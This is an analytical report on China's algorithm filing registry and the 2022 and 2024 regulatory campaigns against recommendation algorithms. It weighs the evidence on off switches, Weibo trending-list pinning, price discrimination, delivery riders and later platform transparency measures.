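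In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing process between April and June 2024. They described two systems. The original algorithm filing was "largely a formality". Public-facing generative AI usually needed a second, much harder filing, for which the company gave provincial officials test accounts before launch and submitted lists of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials could send a model back for several rounds of adjustment. One lawyer said that a company could not formally fail, but could spend a long time repeating these rounds.

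This account fits the text of the Provisions, which let a company file after launch and require only that the filing be complete. "Registration" is therefore a better word for the 2022 campaign than "licensing", which describes what the CAC later built for chatbots. Zhang's lawyers may have been thinking of lighter cases, such as apps that run on another company's approved model, which local offices now register separately. Bit Wise warns that the sources contradict one another and that the procedures kept changing, so the distinction between registration and licensing may have been less clear in practice.

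Press reports can confuse filing with approval. In *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*, Feng described a batch of filings from 2024 as approvals on a whitelist. Those algorithms were covered by rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules, which took effect in January 2023, largely repeated the filing duty from the Provisions, so "approved" probably overstates what officials had checked.

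### From 30 entries to several thousand

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Sheehan predicted this when he called the registry a reusable tool that would make each later AI regulation easier to build. The original filing requirement also remains. In April 2026, the law firm Han Kun still listed it in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* for recommendation algorithms that can shape opinion.

The growth since 2022 is easiest to follow for generative tools. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* compiled the public records up to April 2025, when 250 to 300 new ones were arriving each month. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* extended the count to November 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) give official totals for 2026, but these cover only the newer system for generative AI.

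| Date | What the count covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | First list under the Provisions | 30 algorithms |
| April 2025 | Deep synthesis and generative AI | 3,739 (3,234 and 505) |
| November 2025 | Deep synthesis and generative AI | More than 6,000 |
| 30 June 2026 | Generative AI only | 988 services filed, 598 apps or functions registered |
| 31 October 2026 | Generative AI only | 1,245 services filed, 955 apps or functions registered |

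The "registered" column of the official totals covers products that use a model someone else has already filed. It is growing faster than the other column, and its additions rose from 68 in May and June 2026 to 224 in September and October.

The counts after 2022 all exclude recommendation algorithms, so they don't show growth in the part of the registry that the campaign was meant to fill. They are also an uncertain measure of activity. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records in Trivium's data and DeepSeek had three, mostly because Alibaba has more subsidiaries and apps. Local governments also pay for filings, and Qian found that Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

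### The campaign or the law

The filings show which companies complied on paper during the 2022 campaign, but not which failed to, because the CAC publishes only completed filings. JD.com, Pinduoduo, DiDi and Zhihu are missing from the August 2022 list. They may not have filed, or their filings may still have been pending.

The filings are also a poor record of how algorithms changed. Companies are supposed to report changes within ten working days, but Qian found that few developers of generative tools refiled when they updated their models, and DeepSeek's successive versions appear as a single entry. If the companies behind news and video feeds refiled as rarely, Douyin's entry could be the same whether or not the company rebuilt its ranking system during the campaign.

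It is also unclear how much the campaign contributed to the filings that companies did submit. Reuters' *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) described them as compliance with a "drive by authorities", while McGregor attributed them to the rules that took effect in March. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the duty to file predated the campaign and would have applied to the same companies without it.

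A company that filed by the middle of March should have had its answer by about the end of April, but the first list did not appear until August. Many companies may have filed late, after officials called them, in which case the campaign deserves some of the credit. Or the CAC may have been slow, or may have held finished filings for a single announcement. The companies' submission dates would largely settle this, but the published list doesn't include them.

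## What changed on the platforms, and the campaigns that followed

Most of the new buttons that users found in their apps in 2022 had appeared before the campaign began. It is much harder to establish whether the algorithms behind the buttons changed, because hardly anyone outside the companies took the same measurements before and after April 2022.

### The off switch

On 2 March 2022, a day after the Provisions took effect, an IT professional named Xiong Jie published a test of the new switches for turning off personalised recommendations, which CSIS later translated. Xiong found the switches in the question-and-answer app Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao, but had to hunt for them. With personalisation off, Zhihu's "Select" page offered no more than three new items a day, kept showing answers from many days earlier and sometimes repeated an item on the first page. It never showed anything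 from Zhihu's hot list of its most visited content. Xiong suspected that the company had thinned out the page to get people to turn recommendations back on. This was one person's rough count, and a feed may be dull simply because it lacks personal data. That would not easily explain the missing hot list, however, because a site can show what is popular with everybody without using personal data.

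Some apps had added the button by 15 March, but most had buried it in their privacy and advertising settings, according to *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth* (Li, 2022), a comment piece in the state-run China Daily.

Companies had a commercial reason to hide the option to turn off personalisation. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment in which some Douyin users were paid to go without personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Compared with a control group, those without personalisation used Douyin less afterwards, thought worse of it and reported working or studying more efficiently. Their opinions became neither more nor less polarised, which doesn't fit the theory of information cocoons, though four weeks may be too short to see a change. Gao et al. (2022), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, registered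 what appears to be the same experiment, dated 5 May to 25 July 2022. It therefore ran during the campaign, but it can't measure the campaign's effect because all the groups were equally exposed to it.

There appears to be no public figure for how many people use the switch. A later pilot trial, *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function*, planned to divide 1,200 Douyin users into three groups of 400 to test whether information led them to turn personalisation off. The nearest thing to an audit is *移动应用隐私设置的评价体系构建与实证分析* (2024), which scored the privacy settings of 52 apps and found social media apps the worst overall. Its sample came from the industry ministry's first list of model apps, so the scores probably make the market look better than it is, and a single round of scores can't show change.

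### Trending lists

*Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (Cui and Kertész, 2022) provides a good baseline for trending lists. Cui and Kertész recorded Weibo's hot search list every five minutes from May to September 2020 and counted how many different hashtags held each position over two months. Without intervention, this number should rise fairly smoothly from the top of the list, where topics tend to stay longer, towards the bottom. On Weibo it dropped sharply at positions 8, 16, 28 and 33, as if someone had pinned topics there.

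Cui and Kertész reproduced these drops in a simulation where a topic could pass a chosen anchor position only if its score beat the neighbouring topic's by a set margin. International topics, mostly political, were unusually common among the hashtags that stayed at positions 8, 28 and 33 for more than two hours. The method can't show who intervened or why, but Weibo is the most likely candidate because outsiders would have struggled to hit such exact positions.

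In June 2020, shortly before the two months began, the CAC suspended the list for a week as a penalty for interfering with online communication. That penalty was heavier than any known from the 2022 algorithm campaign, but it evidently did not end the pinning.

Weibo had published its ranking formula on 23 August 2021, a year before the registry's first list came out, so the formula in its filing was already public. Cui and Kertész note in *"Born in Rome" or "Sleeping Beauty"* (2022) that Weibo openly admitted to promoting positive content and to prioritizing official media during major negative events.

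Nobody appears to have repeated the count of positions for the years after 2022, although doing so would take little more than a program that saves the list every few minutes. Weibo's own figures suggest that it now intervenes more. According to Li, Lei and Zhou's *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (2025), Weibo's chief executive said that the number of top-ten topics hosted by media outlets rose 90 percent from the first half of 2024 to the second. That year, 96 percent of trending topics on social news came from media outlets. In 2024, Weibo also began a scheme with media outlets to bring more "positive energy" topics onto the list and give them extra traffic.

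The CAC was still dissatisfied with platforms' trending lists in 2025. *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment* (Li, 2025) reports that it acted against Weibo and the video app Kuaishou that September because celebrity gossip and trivia dominated their lists. Gossip may have been what people were searching for, in which case the CAC wanted platforms to intervene more in the lists, but only in ways it approved.

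### Prices

The usual baseline for algorithmic price discrimination is a survey that the Beijing Consumers Association launched in November 2021. According to Pan's *"算"无遗"策"*, an overview of the law on algorithms, 86.91 percent of respondents believed they had experienced the practice, and 92.33 percent attributed it to companies using big data to market differently to different people.

The survey measures belief because a shopper normally sees only one price. Suppose two people book the same hotel room at the same moment. A regular customer pays 500 yuan, and a new customer with a 50-yuan welcome coupon pays 450. If they compare screens, the regular customer will probably answer "yes" in the next survey, although the hotel app may have given the same coupon to every newcomer. Someone the app did overcharge, but who never compared prices, may answer "no". Publicity also affects the answers,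 so a campaign against the practice could raise the percentage even while the practice declined.

Measuring price discrimination would require comparing the prices shown to pairs of accounts that differ only in purchase history, for the same item at the same time and place, with enough repetitions to rule out chance. The academic literature seems to contain no such test of Chinese platforms from before or after April 2022, so it is unclear whether the 2022 campaign reduced price discrimination, or by how much.

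### Delivery riders

The danger to riders was well known before 2022. *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) cites reports that a food delivery rider was injured or killed in Shanghai about every two and a half days in 2017. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), riders described deadlines of typically about 30 minutes from the customer's order, with perhaps half an hour more in the rain. They liked the extra time but complained about slow restaurants, because a rider who reported the delay could get more time for that order but not for the others already on the bike.

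No comparable series of accident figures covers the following years. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 sources published up to March 2026. Most were one-off surveys, and few followed riders over time or tested a remedy. One survey in Guangzhou, published in 2023, found a median working week of 63 hours. Another, in Hangzhou in 2020, found that riders knowingly took risks, mainly because of deadlines and the need for income.

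Later interviews suggest that couriers still adapt to the software. For *When Data Becomes Judgment*, Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 couriers and 23 customers. Customers treated a stationary dot on the map as a sign of laziness, and couriers sometimes took a slower route because it would look right on the customer's screen. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

Meituan was still docking riders' pay for late deliveries more than two years after the 2022 campaign ended. In Wang's *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* (2025), the company promises to phase out these deductions by the end of 2025. It also lists eight improvements to its algorithms, including measures against fatigue and disclosure of how it allocates orders.

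### Why the campaign is hard to credit

Where platforms did change, several causes were at work. The off switches came in with the Provisions, weeks before the April notice. They also had a basis in the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, which required companies that push content or marketing automatically to offer either an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse. As Pan points out, the same article bans unreasonable price differences. A company that fixed its switch or its prices in mid-2022 could have been obeying either law, whether or not it was inspected. Other Qinglang actions that year dealt with fake traffic and ranking lists.

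Researchers could not use the standard method of comparing companies under the campaign with similar companies outside it, because the rules were national and every large platform had to inspect itself. If the CAC had published the dates of its visits, researchers could at least have compared companies inspected early with those inspected late or never.

Old recommendation algorithms are also hard to study. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (2023) examines how tracking in apps changed after those laws. Outsiders can keep an old copy of an app and look for tracking software in it, but a recommendation system runs on the company's servers, so they can't test the old one once the company has replaced it.

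### The 2024 campaign

In a notice dated 12 November 2024 and made public on 24 November, the four bodies behind the Provisions ordered a follow-up campaign on information cocoons, trending lists, riders' working conditions and price discrimination. It ran until 14 February 2025. According to Asia Financial, companies examined and corrected themselves by the end of the year, and officials reviewed the results in January and pressed companies that fell short. National and local officials then analysed the remaining difficulties and planned further measures, Asia Financial reports.

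This time companies also received a checklist, which Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao goes through in *"清朗行动"视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The table lists some of the checklist's items alongside the Provisions.

| Subject | Provisions, 2022 | Checklist, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | Convenient to use; recommendations stop at once | The app must also keep working normally and not pester users to switch back on |
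| User tags | Users can choose or delete them | Users can skip choosing interests and can see the tags in use; "not interested" must reduce similar content |
| Trending lists | No manipulation | Explain the ranking with examples; keep logs of times, positions and the data behind each score |
| Prices | No unreasonable differences based on habits or preferences | Same original price for every user; publish coupon rules; give the true reason when a coupon claim fails |

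Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) reports that platforms had to disclose how they estimate delivery times and plan routes, and to promptly handle riders' appeals over delays caused by accidents or severe weather. Officials would also act against shortened delivery times.

The 2022 campaign may have failed to fix the problems it targeted. The government named the same four abuses again less than two years after it ended, and Li (2024), in *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms*, finds that the new order closely echoed the 2022 guidance. Repetition alone is weak evidence of failure, since the CAC runs Qinglang actions every year and returns to many subjects regardless of earlier results. The details of the checklist are stronger evidence. It requires apps to keep working normally after users turn recommendations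 off, which addresses the complaint Xiong made about Zhihu in March 2022. The regulator evidently thought this requirement still needed to be stated.

The other reading is that 2022 was a first round that made closer checks possible. By 2024 companies had algorithm security staff, internal rules and filings, and officials had seen enough self-assessments to know what to ask for. The required logs fit this account well. They record positions and scores for each minute, so an inspector could look directly for the kind of pinning that Cui and Kertész had to infer from outside. Shanghai's inspectors reported specific faults after the 2024 campaign, whereas no such findings are known from 2022.

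But much of the second campaign's checklist did not depend on the first. Any phone user could have written the items on switches and tags in spring 2022. Not everyone saw the second campaign as a continuation, either. *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform* (Guan, Sun and Bao, 2025) describes a new round of regulation aimed at platform rules and algorithms, whereas the previous round had concentrated on expansion and competition. The first campaign probably did leave behind an apparatus that the second could use, but the CAC is less likely to have planned it that way, and faults that users could see for themselves went uncorrected between the two campaigns.

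### What companies did in 2025

The 2024 campaign produced far more public promises than the 2022 one. In January 2025, Douyin announced ten measures and a new centre to make its algorithms more transparent, according to Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025). Although Douyin had promised to help with information cocoons, a company vice president, Li Liang, denied days later that its recommendations create them, as TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reports.

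It also opened a website explaining how it recommends and moderates videos. Most of the signals Feng mentions in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure* were already in ByteDance's August 2022 filing.

Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, reports that Douyin let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and that the social shopping app Xiaohongshu added an "Explore More" button. The information came from a May 2025 announcement by the CAC, which also credited Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili with improvements. In the same announcement, a CAC official conceded that some of the new functions worked poorly, that recommended content was of low quality and that feeds still fell short of public expectations. The admission deserves some weight because the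 CAC had an incentive to present its campaign as a success.

In August 2025, the Beijing office told large platforms to publish the basic principles, aims and workings of their algorithms (MLex, *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules*, 2025). Article 16 of the Provisions had required nearly the same disclosure since March 2022. Either the platforms had not complied for three years, or officials had accepted very limited disclosures.

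Outside assessment was more favorable. Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025) reports that a ranking by the research group Ranking Digital Rights found major improvements in transparency at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. But a company can describe its policies better without changing what its users see.

### The method continues

The CAC still reports its campaigns mainly by counting deletions. In December 2026 its director, Zhuang Rongwen, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that more than 60 Qinglang actions between 2021 and 2025 had removed 828 million items and dealt with 170 million accounts. Cowhig (2026) translates the article in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*. The earlier official total for accounts was 1.34 billion for 2021 alone, which is consistent with Zhuang's figure only if the CAC changed what it counts. Zhuang's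 totals also do not separate the two algorithm campaigns from the rest.

By then the CAC had applied the method to newer technology. Its 2026 campaign on AI services pursued unregistered models, among other faults.
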